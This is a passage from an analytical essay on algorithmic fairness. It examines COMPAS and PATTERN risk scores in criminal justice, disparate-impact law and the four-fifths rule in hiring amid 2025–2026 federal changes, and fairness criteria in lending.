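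Even when a committee agrees on the claim, the groups and the pattern, the recommendation can depend on a single number. If a year of side effects is as bad as losing 0.45 years of healthy life, rather than 0.8, a low scorer loses an average of 0.36 years with the drug and 0.40 without it, so under maximin the hospital should treat all 200 patients. The recommendation changes at 0.5, and the committee could easily disagree about whether a year of side effects is worse than that.

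## Choosing in criminal justice

A court that uses a risk score to decide whom to detain has to weigh the harm of jailing someone against the crime that detention might prevent, much as the hospital weighs side effects against illness. The COMPAS dispute was about who is harmed by the mistakes once a cut-off is in place.

### What ProPublica counted

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* uses scores that the sheriff's office of Broward County, Florida, supplied for all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. COMPAS's developer, then called Northpointe, labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica grouped medium and high as "higher risk" because, according to Northpointe's guide, both attract more interest from supervision agencies. It defined reoffending as a new offence within two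 years that led to a jail booking, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date.

For the final count, the reporters used 7,214 people for whom they believed they had two years of records:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
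| **False positive rate** | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| **False negative rate** | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| **New arrests among people labelled higher risk** | 63% | 59% |
| **New arrests among people labelled low risk** | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica also compared defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal histories and the same later record. Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score.

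### The replies

Northpointe replied that ProPublica had neglected the base rates, and it preferred to measure how often each label was wrong. By that measure, the higher-risk label was wrong for 37% of the black defendants who received it and 41% of the white defendants who did. Northpointe also objected that ProPublica had inflated the false positive rates by merging the medium and high labels.

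ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* replied that the disparity was starker when only "high" counted as a flag, with black defendants three times as likely as white ones to be wrongly labelled. That is true if the disparity is measured as a ratio. The response also notes that a higher-risk label raises the odds of a new arrest by a factor of 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for black ones, and wrongly infers that a white defendant with the label is more likely to reoffend than a black defendant with the same label. Black defendants started from higher odds, and in ProPublica's own table 63% of them were re-arrested after a higher-risk label, compared with 59% of white defendants.

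Three criminal justice researchers, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, took the other side in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, which reanalysed the same data for 5,278 black and white defendants. Their test, taken from the professional standards for educational and psychological testing, was whether a given score goes with the same outcome in each group. Among black defendants, 35% of those labelled low risk, 56% of those labelled medium and 75% of those labelled high were re-arrested, compared with 29%, 53% and 73% among white defendants. Within each race, there was about a 70% chance that a randomly chosen defendant who was re-arrested had a higher score than a randomly chosen one who was not. Adding race to the score did not significantly improve the predictions.

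They also rejected ProPublica's 45% figure because it came from a model that explained a score partly by what the defendant did afterwards. They pointed out that Northpointe had built its reoffending scales for people on probation or parole, not for people awaiting trial. That objection counts against Broward County, which was using the scales before trial, at least as much as it does against ProPublica.

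Yet their own recount reproduces ProPublica's main finding:

| What counts as a flag | False positive rate, black / white | False negative rate, black / white |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or high | 42% / 22% | 28% / 50% |
| High only | 14% / 5% | 62% / 80% |

ProPublica had shown that black defendants who stayed free of arrest were about twice as likely as their white counterparts to carry the higher-risk label, but not that the label overstated black defendants' risk of arrest relative to white defendants'. Northpointe and Flores et al. had shown that the labels predicted arrest about equally well for both races, which leaves open whether arrest was the right thing to predict and whether anyone should go to jail because of the label. Neither side had measured how many people judges detained because of COMPAS.

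All of them had also missed an error in the data. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had correctly dropped people assessed after 1 April 2014 who had no new arrest, since two years had not yet passed, but had kept those who had one. This selected the data by outcome and added 998 people with new arrests. Without them, the overall re-arrest rate falls from 45% to 36%, and the higher-risk label is followed by a new arrest for 55% of black defendants and 49% of white ones. The false positive rates do not change, because everyone added had a new arrest, and the false negative rates barely change. In the corrected data, about half the people COMPAS labelled higher risk had no new arrest within two years.

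### Jail or help

As in the 200-person example, which group has grounds to complain depends on whether a flag leads to jail or to help. Black defendants do if the court detains the people it flags. If the court offered those people drug treatment or housing instead, white defendants would have grounds to complain, because COMPAS missed a larger share of the white defendants who were later arrested.

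In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), the legal scholar Sandra Mayson argues that all prediction, whether by a judge or a formula, projects the past into the future, so no redesign of the formula will remove the inequality in a racially unequal society. But the state can choose how it responds to risk. Mayson thinks it should offer support instead of restraint wherever possible, which would make an accurate score useful to the people it flags.

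There is some evidence that a score can reduce detention. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial in Virginia in which researchers randomly chose which pretrial agencies would adopt supervision guidelines based on a risk tool. Defendants handled by those agencies were nearly twice as likely to be released, and the people released were on average less risky. But if a flag brings support that requires weekly appointments, and the defendant goes to jail for missing one, an auditor should count the flag as a burden.

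### Arrests and crimes

COMPAS is roughly calibrated to arrests. For example, Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that 61% of black defendants and 60% of white defendants with a score of 7 were arrested again. Whether it is calibrated to crime depends on how likely reoffenders of each race are to be caught.

The corrected data allow a rough test if we assume that everyone with a new arrest had reoffended. Among defendants labelled higher-risk, 55% of black defendants and 49% of white defendants were re-arrested. Their reoffending rates would be equal if police were about 12% more likely to arrest a black reoffender than a white one. If the difference in policing were larger, black defendants with this label would have reoffended less often than white defendants with it, and COMPAS would be miscalibrated against them. For the low-risk label, reoffending rates would be equal if the difference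 in policing were roughly a quarter. Court records don't show the true difference, but 12% is not large, and it would be surprising if the difference were always smaller for minor drug offences, which police find mostly by looking for them.

The gap remains here even when the prediction is of violent crime instead, which is the usual remedy. Flores and colleagues found that 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants had a new arrest for violence, a proportionally wider gap than for arrests of any kind (52% and 39%). This is evidence against the idea that heavier patrols explain the whole difference, but it doesn't refute it, because police also decide which fights become assault charges.

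Mayson goes further and concludes that outcomes nobody can measure without racial distortion cannot justify coercion. A court that accepted this would stop detaining people for their risk of "any arrest" and specify the harms it wants to prevent.

### One cut-off or two

Suppose the court has chosen to focus on violent crime. Corbett-Davies and colleagues use a simple model in which detaining a defendant prevents a violent crime with probability p, the defendant's risk, but also does harm c, measured in prevented crimes. Detention is worthwhile when p is greater than c. If c is the same for everyone, the best rule is a single cut-off for risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that if detention rates or false positive rates must be equal across races, the best rule generally needs a separate cut-off for each race.

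They then estimated the price, using ProPublica's records of 3,377 black and white defendants. They trained a new model to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years, without using race, and had every rule detain 30% of defendants. With a single cut-off, the rule detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white ones. Among people who would not have been arrested for violence, it detained 32% and 14%. The constrained rules compare with it as follows:

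| Requirement | Detainees whom the single cut-off would release | Increase in violent crime by people released |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

At the violent re-arrest rates from Flores and colleagues, about 63 of every 1,000 defendants would be released under the single cut-off and then arrested for violence. Equalizing false positive rates would raise that number by four or five. Of the 300 people then detained, 42 would have been released under the single cut-off. With two groups and a fixed total, all 42 would be white, and they would replace 42 black defendants at higher risk.

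That exchange depends on keeping detention at 30%. A court could instead equalise the rates by releasing more black defendants and detaining nobody new. This would mean more crime and less detention, but the study does not estimate these effects. The sample also follows ProPublica's rule, which keeps people who were rearrested early but drops others without two full years of records, so the estimate of 63 is probably too high.

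### Harm beyond the defendant

The larger assumption is that c, the cost of detention, is the same for everyone. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that it could vary between people. They also call their measure "immediate utility" because it leaves out the long-term effects of decisions on a community.

Aziz Huq, a law professor who co-wrote the study, takes up that omission in *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (2019). Huq would judge a tool by the net burden it places on a racial minority, including its long-run effect on racial inequality. When a court jails someone, a family may lose its income and a child may lose a parent. These losses may do more damage where many neighbours are already in jail, as Long also accepts. If such effects raise c from 0.3 to 0.4 for black defendants, the rule "detain when p is greater than c" sets a cut-off of 0.4 for them and 0.3 for others,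 so equal concern requires different cut-offs.

The benefits of detention also have to be weighed. Victims often live near the people who harm them, so releasing a dangerous defendant can hurt the same community that detention hurts. The case for a higher cut-off is therefore strongest for minor offences, where detention prevents little harm but causes just as much. This argument would lead to equal false positive rates only by coincidence. It bases the gap between cut-offs on how much harm detention does, which could justify a smaller or larger gap than equal rates would require.

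A harder objection is that race is a crude stand-in for this harm. Jailing a black defendant with no dependants may do less damage than jailing a white single mother. A court could measure the harm Huq cares about by asking directly about children, jobs and caring duties, although the effects on a whole neighbourhood would still be hard to attribute to one defendant.

US law points in the same direction. When a government treats people differently by race, courts apply strict scrutiny under the equal protection clause, which requires the government to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court said that outside university admissions its cases had accepted only two such interests: remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law, and preventing imminent danger in prisons, such as a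 race riot. Equalising error rates is neither of these, and Huq's broader aim probably isn't either. But a single cut-off with unequal effects is constitutional unless someone adopted it in order to discriminate.

The law therefore blocks the most direct way of equalising error rates but leaves other ways of reducing them, such as raising the cut-off for everybody. In the recount by Flores and colleagues, flagging only defendants rated "high", rather than "medium or high", cuts the number of black defendants wrongly flagged from 641 to 211, and the number of white defendants from 282 to 61. The gap in false positive rates shrinks from 20 percentage points to 9, although the ratio grows from about 2 to 3. But COMPAS then misses most of the people who are re-arrested, in both groups. People who object mainly to needless jailing will accept that trade-off more readily than people who object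 mainly to inequality.

### The federal prison tool

COMPAS is a private product. Its nearest official counterpart is PATTERN, which the Federal Bureau of Prisons uses to classify prisoners as minimum, low, medium or high risk. The First Step Act of 2018 required such a tool and a yearly review of its accuracy and racial neutrality. Prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days they take part in approved programmes, and those who stay in the minimum or low categories can earn another five. A false positive can therefore deprive a prisoner of about two months of credit for each year of participation.

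The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) applied PATTERN to 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019, and followed them for three years. PATTERN has separate instruments for men and women, and for any reoffending and violent reoffending. These are the main results for any reoffending, where a flag means medium or high risk:

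| | Flagged people who reoffend | False positive rate | False negative rate | Reoffending at the same score, compared with white people of the same sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 72% | 19% | 37% | |
| Black men | 66% | 41% | 23% | 6.6 points lower |
| Hispanic men | 66% | 23% | 39% | 4.3 points lower |
| Native American men | 83% | 41% | 25% | 12.5 points higher |
| White women | 63% | 11% | 64% | |
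| Black women | 54% | 13% | 57% | 7.9 points lower |
| Hispanic women | 57% | 9% | 69% | 4.4 points lower |
| Native American women | 80% | 11% | 64% | 11.1 points higher |

Northpointe could answer the complaint about false positives by pointing out that its labels were about equally reliable for Black and white defendants. That defense isn't available for this part of PATTERN, because Black prisoners have higher false positive rates than white prisoners of the same sex and also reoffend less often at the same score. Base rates don't justify the result for women either. Black women reoffended less often than white women (27% against 34%), yet PATTERN put a slightly larger share of Black women in the higher-risk categories (21% against just under 20%).

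The instruments for violence err in the opposite direction. At the same score, Black men were 4.9 points more likely than white men to be arrested for violence. One possible explanation is that race affects arrests for lesser offences and arrests for violence in different ways, in which case no single correction would fix both instruments. The violent category also includes weapons offences, which police often discover through stops and searches, so predicting only violent arrests does not fully remove the effect of policing decisions on the data.

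Using separate risk instruments for men and women is one way to adjust for sex. Without that adjustment, a high-risk rating can correspond to different reoffending rates for men and women. ProPublica found that 61% of men whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of women. Northpointe sold a version for women, but Broward County did not use it. Courts apply a less demanding test to distinctions by sex than by race, which helps explain why a government tool can have separate instruments by sex but not by race.

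The National Institute of Justice puts calibration first. It says its leading concern is that people of different races with the same score reoffend at different rates, and it accepts that a fair tool might still flag some races more often than others. In April 2022 the Attorney General changed the cut-offs for any reoffending, which reduced the racial gap in classifications. But changing cut-offs cannot equalize reoffending rates among people with the same score, and the gap in those rates has since grown for Black men and women.

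The more promising idea is to predict new convictions instead of new arrests. In September 2023 the Bureau of Prisons began working with the University of California, Berkeley, to collect the necessary data. A conviction is better evidence of a crime than an arrest is, but it also depends on prosecutors, plea bargains and the quality of the defence. If the effects of these differ by race, some of the distortion will remain.

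The Act requires a revalidation of PATTERN every year, but as of January 2026 the Federal Bureau of Prisons' list of official reports on the Act, *AG Reports on FSA*, contained none newer than August 2024. The missing report was due to cover the first people whose PATTERN scores could have affected their release. In September 2026 the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced a new office to manage the time credits. The announcement lists the office's duties, from calculating credits to evaluating programmes, but does not mention PATTERN or its racial disparities.

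### Whether a prediction justifies detention

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that comparing groups hides the prior question of whether a prediction justifies detaining anyone.

The single cut-off in the 2017 study illustrates the objection. It satisfies one attractive idea of equality and prevents as much violence as the model can while detaining 30% of defendants. But the study's figures, combined with the violent re-arrest rates from Flores and colleagues, imply that about two in three of the people detained would not have been arrested for violence. These people are awaiting trial, and no court would convict on a one-in-three probability of guilt.

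Defenders of risk scores reply that judges already detain people on predictions, usually less accurate ones. Flores and colleagues cite decades of research in which statistical tools predicted better than unaided professional judgment, and they warn that abandoning the tools could stall efforts to shrink the prison population. The Supreme Court has also accepted detention for dangerousness in principle, in *United States v. Salerno* (1987). But this reply only compares two ways of choosing whom to detain. It would answer Narayanan if courts had already tried supervision, reminders and treatment, and detained only people whom nothing else could make safe to release.

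### What would defeat each measure

If a court is going to detain some people, calibration within groups has the best claim to be a minimum requirement. A judge who treats two defendants with the same score alike should not end up jailing one at a lower risk than the other, yet PATTERN remained miscalibrated for years while under official review. This case for calibration fails if arrests reflect policing closely enough. For COMPAS, a 12% difference in the chance of arrest would be enough to reverse the comparison between groups among people labelled higher risk.

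The case for equal false positive rates is strongest where needless detention does lasting damage and one community already bears most of that damage. Equal rates are a poor target if a court achieves them by jailing lower-risk white defendants, since that does nothing for the black defendants who were wrongly detained before. A court that lowers the higher rate by releasing more defendants avoids this objection, but it must still justify the additional crime.

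The case for equal detention rates depends on the claim that the gap in offending between races is an artefact of police records. That case would fail if a similar gap appeared in a source that police do not control, such as surveys that ask victims about their attackers. The violent arrests in Broward County suggest that the gap is real, but they do not settle the question. Until there is better evidence, a court has more reason to narrow the list of crimes it detains people for than to equalise the share of each race it detains.

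## Choosing in hiring

Employers use scores to decide whom to give a chance, unlike courts, which use them to detain people. In the 200-person example, suppose the outcome is success in a job and a flag is an invitation to interview. Most of the complaints then come from group B, as they do when a flag means a loan.

US employment law has a procedure for gaps like this one. The procedure starts from demographic parity but does not require it.

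### A gap that calls for a justification

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the ban covers neutral practices as well as deliberate exclusion. Duke Power had required a high-school education or a pass on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded black workers, and neither was closely related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company. Congress wrote this rule into Title VII in 1991.

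In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), Justice Department lawyers attack the way federal agencies have applied this law, but their outline of the procedure is the standard one:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
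3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

For the first step, agencies have used the four-fifths rule since 1978, when the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under this rule of thumb, a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of disparate impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Agencies can also act on a smaller gap if it is statistically and practically significant, or disregard a larger one if it is based on only a few applicants.

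The calibrated rule invites 50% of A and 20% of B, a ratio of 0.40, so the employer would have to justify its score. It probably could, because 80% of the people it invites would succeed, compared with 41% of all applicants, and the correlation between score and success is 0.58, which is high for a hiring test. The employer could then keep using the rule unless someone found a better alternative.

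A departure from demographic parity therefore calls for justification. Title VII expressly does not require preferential treatment to correct an imbalance. A balanced result is not a complete defence either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), black candidates passed a state's written exam at 68% of the white rate, but the state then promoted a larger share of its black candidates than of its white ones. The Supreme Court still let black candidates who had failed the exam challenge it.

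The Guidelines also contain a check that resembles base-rate tracking. They treat a test as possibly unfair if one group scores lower and the difference does not show up in job performance. A gap in selection rates is therefore a reason to examine the test, but whether the test is unfair depends on how the groups perform on the job.

### Why equal error rates still miss four-fifths

An employer might hope that equalising the error rates would also close the gap in invitations. In the example, it nearly does:

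| Rule | Invited from A | Invited from B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated score, invite at 0.8 | 50% | 20% | 0.40 |
| Equalised odds by randomising | 33.8% | 26.5% | 0.78 |
| Perfect prediction | 50% | 32% | 0.64 |

A group's selection rate depends on its base rate p as well as on how the rule treats each kind of applicant:

> selection rate = p × true positive rate + (1 − p) × false positive rate

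When the error rates are equal, the group with the higher base rate is interviewed at a higher rate. With these base rates, the ratio of the two groups' interview rates reaches 0.80 only if good applicants are at most 3.5 times as likely as the others to get an interview. Under the equalised-odds rule they are four times as likely (54.1% against 13.5%). The employer could pass by making its selection slightly less accurate, whereas perfect prediction would lower the ratio further.

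An agency might overlook the 0.78 ratio in this case. If both groups had the same chance of an interview, a gap this size would arise about one time in four with 100 applicants in each group. With 1,000 in each, it would rarely arise by chance.

### What an employer may do about the gap

If A and B are racial groups, the equalised-odds rule is almost certainly illegal. It guarantees an interview to a high scorer in B but gives a high scorer in A a 68% chance of one. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results of employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Even if a court decided that a résumé score is not a "test", rejecting someone because of their race would still be disparate treatment.

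Under the ban, reaching four-fifths means interviewing fewer people who would succeed. Suppose the employer has time for 70 interviews. Under the calibrated rule, 56 of the people interviewed would succeed. If the employer could treat the groups differently, it could reach four-fifths by inviting about 39 people from A and 31 from B, and about 49 of the 70 would succeed. If it has to give everyone with the same score the same chance, it can reach four-fifths only by giving low scorers half the chance of high scorers, and only about 36 would succeed.

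An employer also cannot simply discard a test after seeing the results. New Haven did this after an exam for promoting firefighters, in which minority candidates passed at about half the white rate. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated against the candidates who would have been promoted. To discard the results because of race, the city needed a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case. The gap in pass rates was not enough, because the city could still have defended the exam if it was job-related and had no equally good alternative.

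Under *Ricci*, employers may consider race while designing a test, before anyone takes it, to give everyone a fair opportunity. The design stage is the best time to seek a remedy. Like the lender's new records, a short work sample given to all applicants could identify ten more people in B to invite, eight of whom would succeed. The ratio would rise only to 0.60, but the employer would have treated nobody differently because of race.

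It is less clear how the distinction applies to software, because a vendor that retrains its model every month is both designing next month's test and altering the results of the current one.

### The federal retreat

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and directed agencies to give enforcing it low priority. But an executive order cannot amend Title VII. In February 2026, the EEOC asked the Justice Department whether the doctrine was constitutional as the agency applied it. On 9 June, the department's Office of Legal Counsel answered that it was not.

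The argument is about pressure. Nearly every hiring practice affects some protected group more than another, so an employer that fears lawsuits has a reason to manage its numbers by race. The Constitution restricts racial discrimination by the government, and the opinion concludes that the government therefore may not push employers into it. To save the statute, the Office of Legal Counsel reads disparate impact as a way of detecting intentional discrimination that is hard to prove directly. On this reading:

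- The employer need only show that a practice is rational or helpful for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are presumptively job-related.
- The applicant must prove that the particular practice, rather than something outside the employer's control, caused the gap.
- The applicant must also identify an alternative with less impact that works equally well, taking cost into account.

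The opinion also rejects the Guidelines' rules on validation studies, which employers use to show that a test is job-related. The Guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for a study that compares test scores with job performance.

Former EEOC leaders published a rebuttal on 1 July, which the law firm Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises. They point out that since 1964 Title VII has also covered practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, wording that refers to effects. They object that the opinion relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia in *Ricci* that no other justice joined, and on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 case about drawing congressional districts. They also say the opinion offers no evidence that the doctrine pushes employers into decisions based on race.

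The pressure is plausible, since interviewing a few more people from B may cost less than a validation study. In *Ricci*, New Haven gave in to the pressure, as the Office of Legal Counsel emphasises, but it lost in court for doing so, which gives other employers a reason to resist.

The opinion's proposed standard for employers is harder to reconcile with the statute. In 1989 the Supreme Court left applicants with the burden of persuasion on business justification. Congress overrode that part of the decision in 1991, as the opinion recounts. The proposed standard presumes that tests are job-related, which returns much of the burden to applicants. The third requirement has a similar problem, because it makes applicants identify an alternative practice in every case. Under the usual procedure, they need one only if the employer has already justified its own practice.

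The Office of Legal Counsel also has to explain *Griggs*, where the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. It argues that there was at least a serious risk of such intent, since Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced its new test on the day Title VII took effect. That may well be true of the company, but the Supreme Court said that good intentions would not have made the tests lawful.

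The two standards would probably give the same answer for a score as informative as the one in the example, but they differ for weak scores. Suppose an employer uses another score and also invites 50 people from A and 20 from B, but only 31 of the 70 would succeed. If the employer chose 70 people by lottery, about 29 would succeed. The employer could truthfully call the score helpful and keep using it under the Office of Legal Counsel's standard, although using it means rejecting most of B for almost no gain.

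Automated screening makes intent an even less useful test. Former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows warns in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that these systems can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain. If a model learned this pattern of rejections from old records, there may be no motive to detect.

### What the agencies have withdrawn

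The EEOC plans to rescind the Guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) projects a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. The rescission went to the White House for review in the autumn, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but the EEOC had not yet issued it. An employer should check the Federal Register before relying on the Guidelines or abandoning them.

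Other agencies have moved faster. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, cited the June opinion when it removed the Guidelines from its hiring regulations, though it kept the requirement that selection be job-related. HR Daily Advisor reports that the Labor Department rescinded the contractor regulations containing the Guidelines, effective 26 October. Three days later, the EEOC announced that it had withdrawn its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records.

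The agencies may also stop collecting the figures. In July the EEOC (2026) proposed to end the annual reports in which employers break down their workforce by race and sex. According to the law firm Seyfarth, Commissioner Kotagal objected that disparate-impact analysis and validation studies need such data, and Chair Lucas replied by citing the June opinion. A separate plan to drop the Guidelines' record-keeping rules could matter more for the four-fifths comparison, because those rules cover applicants, while the annual reports cover employees.

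### What remains in force

Title VII itself remains in force. The EEOC acknowledges that Title VII lets it make binding regulations only about procedure, records and reporting, so the Guidelines' standards were never law in their own right. The June opinion does not bind the courts, and applicants can still sue. National Law Review points out that employers who are sued will have lost their accepted method of proving that a test is job-related. Judges may still use the Guidelines' principles, so employers have a reason to keep their validation records.

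The best-known private case is *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with a disability, alleges that employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In 2024 the judge let him pursue the claim that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. In 2025 she let the age-discrimination claim go forward on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

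The June opinion would not block that age claim even if courts adopted its reasoning. Age discrimination falls under a different statute, and the Office of Legal Counsel expressly declines to address it because the Constitution treats age differently from race. The case also complicates the advice in Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) that plaintiffs will generally pursue the employer rather than the vendor, because they may pursue both.

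States have been adding rules while federal agencies withdraw theirs. Daily Report notes that some jurisdictions prohibit AI tools with a disparate impact unless the employer can show business necessity. States including California and New Jersey have enacted or proposed requirements such as bias testing and notices to applicants.

New York City has enforced an audit rule since July 2023. An employer that relies substantially on an automated tool for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year and must publish a summary. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If the tool produces scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. Both methods give 0.40 in the 200-person example.

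The city sets no minimum, so an employer can publish the 0.40 and keep using the tool. The required calculation also doesn't measure whether the tool predicts performance. A lottery would get a result close to 1, so it would look better in an audit than the calibrated score. The city has in effect adopted the first step of the Title VII procedure without the second, so readers of an audit have to ask for the justification themselves.

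### People the employer never hired

Suppose the employer hires all 70 people it flags. A year later, it knows that 80% of the people hired from each group did well. It can now check predictive parity, but it can't calculate either error rate or the base rates, because nobody knows how the other 130 applicants would have done. Selection rates require no performance data, which helps explain why the law begins with them.

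The missing evidence can hide a large mistake. If 40% of the low scorers in B would have succeeded, instead of 20%, the employer's records would look the same. But B's base rate would be 48%, almost equal to A's, so most of the base-rate gap that seemed to explain the employer's choices would not exist. B's false negative rate would be 67% instead of 50%.

The employer can find out by hiring some low scorers at random from both groups. If it hired one in ten of them, it would hire eight from B and expect either 1.6 or 3.2 to succeed, too few to tell the two possibilities apart. With a hundred times as many applicants, the expected successes would be 160 or 320. A small employer therefore has to rely on a vendor that can pool results from many customers, or on a test whose content plainly matches the work.

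Validation studies have the same problem. All 70 hires in the example scored 0.8, so their scores cannot correlate with anything, although the score is a good predictor among applicants. Without a statistical adjustment for this restricted range of scores, a good test can look worthless. One item in the Guidelines calls for employers to report any such adjustment, but the Office of Legal Counsel lists that item among its examples of excessive detail.

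Even for the people an employer hires, the outcome is often a manager's rating. Suppose 16 of the 20 people hired from B are good employees, but managers rate a quarter of those 16 as failures. Only 12 of the 20 then seem to have succeeded. A model trained on these ratings, with other details that reveal the group, will give similar applicants from B a score of 0.6. If the employer invites only people who score at least 0.7, it stops hiring from B and gets no new evidence that could correct the mistake. More objective records, such as completed work or time in the job, could expose the problem, unless managers control those too.

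### Scarce places and shared software

The number of vacancies can decide whether a test passes the four-fifths rule. Groups C and D, from the discussion of error rates, show how. Each has 100 people, and the scores stay the same throughout:

| Lowest score that gets an interview | Invited from C | Invited from D | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 80% | 50% | 0.63 |
| 0.6 | 60% | 30% | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 40% | 10% | 0.25 |

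An employer with few places takes only the highest scorers, where the two groups differ most. This lowers the ratio of the groups' selection rates, even though the test is no more biased. A company that accepts 98% of one group and 80% of another has a ratio of 0.82 and passes the four-fifths rule, but it rejects the second group ten times as often. It is best to compare ratios between tests that select about the same number of people.

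Because places are scarce, every change of rule takes places from some applicants and gives them to others. This equally strengthens the complaints of a high scorer in group A who loses a place by lottery and of someone in group B who lost one because of a bad test.

An applicant whom one employer misjudges can usually try another, but this doesn't help if both use the same software. In the example, half of the people in B who would succeed have a low score. If ten employers used separate tests that made independent mistakes at that rate, about one good applicant in a thousand would fail all ten, compared with half if all ten used the same score. The false negative rate is 50% for every employer in both cases, so auditing each employer separately would miss the difference.

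### The case for each measure in hiring

Calibration within groups fits the ban on separate cut-offs, because the employer can apply one cut-off to everyone without taking weaker candidates from one group than from another. Lippert-Rasmussen's hiring committee example gives a reason to doubt that every departure from calibration is unfair. The larger weakness is that employers can usually check calibration only among the people they hired, which does not show whether the scores were calibrated for the people they turned away.

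In hiring, the moral case for equal false negative rates is stronger than the case for equal false positive rates. A job is a benefit, and someone who would do it well has a serious complaint if the employer overlooks good applicants from their group more often. A bad hire mainly harms the employer and the applicant who could have had the place. But employers need evidence about rejected applicants to measure false negative rates, and they cannot lawfully equalise them by treating the same score differently by race. Equal false negative rates are more useful as a goal when choosing or improving a test, as with the work sample that identified eight more good applicants in B.

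Demographic parity is most useful as a warning sign. An employer can calculate it at every stage from its own records, before anyone starts work, and biased performance ratings cannot distort it. If the test predicts job performance well, parity is a poor target for the final choice, because the employer would have to reject people who would probably succeed. If nobody has validated the test, the employer has little evidence to justify a selection-rate ratio of 0.40.

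At the first interview, the measures conflict less, because an extra interview takes only an hour or two. Suppose the employer invites all the high scorers and half of the low scorers, chosen at random from both groups. It then interviews 75 people from A and 60 from B, and 60 is exactly four-fifths of 75. The Office of Legal Counsel regards even a neutral change as discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, so the employer's reason for the change could matter in a dispute. A good reason unrelated to the ratio is that the extra 65 interviews would reach 13 more people who would do the job well, eight of them in B.

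## Choosing in lending

An extra loan can do much more harm than an extra interview to an applicant who turns out to be unsuitable, because a borrower who defaults may end up with fees, debt collectors and a damaged credit record. A lender can therefore fail people either by refusing applicants who would have repaid or by lending to applicants who can't repay.

Suppose that in the 200-person example the outcome is repayment and a flag is a loan. If the lender replaces the calibrated rule with the equalised-odds rule, A loses 13 repaid loans, while B gains only about one and has about five more defaults (see the discussion of levelling down).

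The good borrowers in A who lose their loans by lottery have an obvious objection, but people in B can object too. The lender knew that each of its extra borrowers in B had only a 20% chance of repaying. They asked for the money, but they may not have known those odds. The lender also still refuses nearly half of B's good borrowers. The only people who clearly benefit are one good borrower in B and three people in A who no longer get loans they would have defaulted on.

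With the new records on ten of B's low scorers, B gets 24 repaid loans and 6 defaults, without making A worse off. Much of the dispute over fair lending is about whether lenders have to look for such improvements.

### Profits under different lending rules

Hardt and colleagues tested their criteria in 2016 on FICO scores, the credit scores that most US lenders use. They had 301,536 scores from 2003, for people in four racial groups. A person counted as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. The study assumed that a loan was profitable if the risk of default was below 18%. The most profitable policy set a separate cut-off for each race, and the others earned these shares of its profit:

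| Lending rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity (equal approval rates among people who would repay) | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

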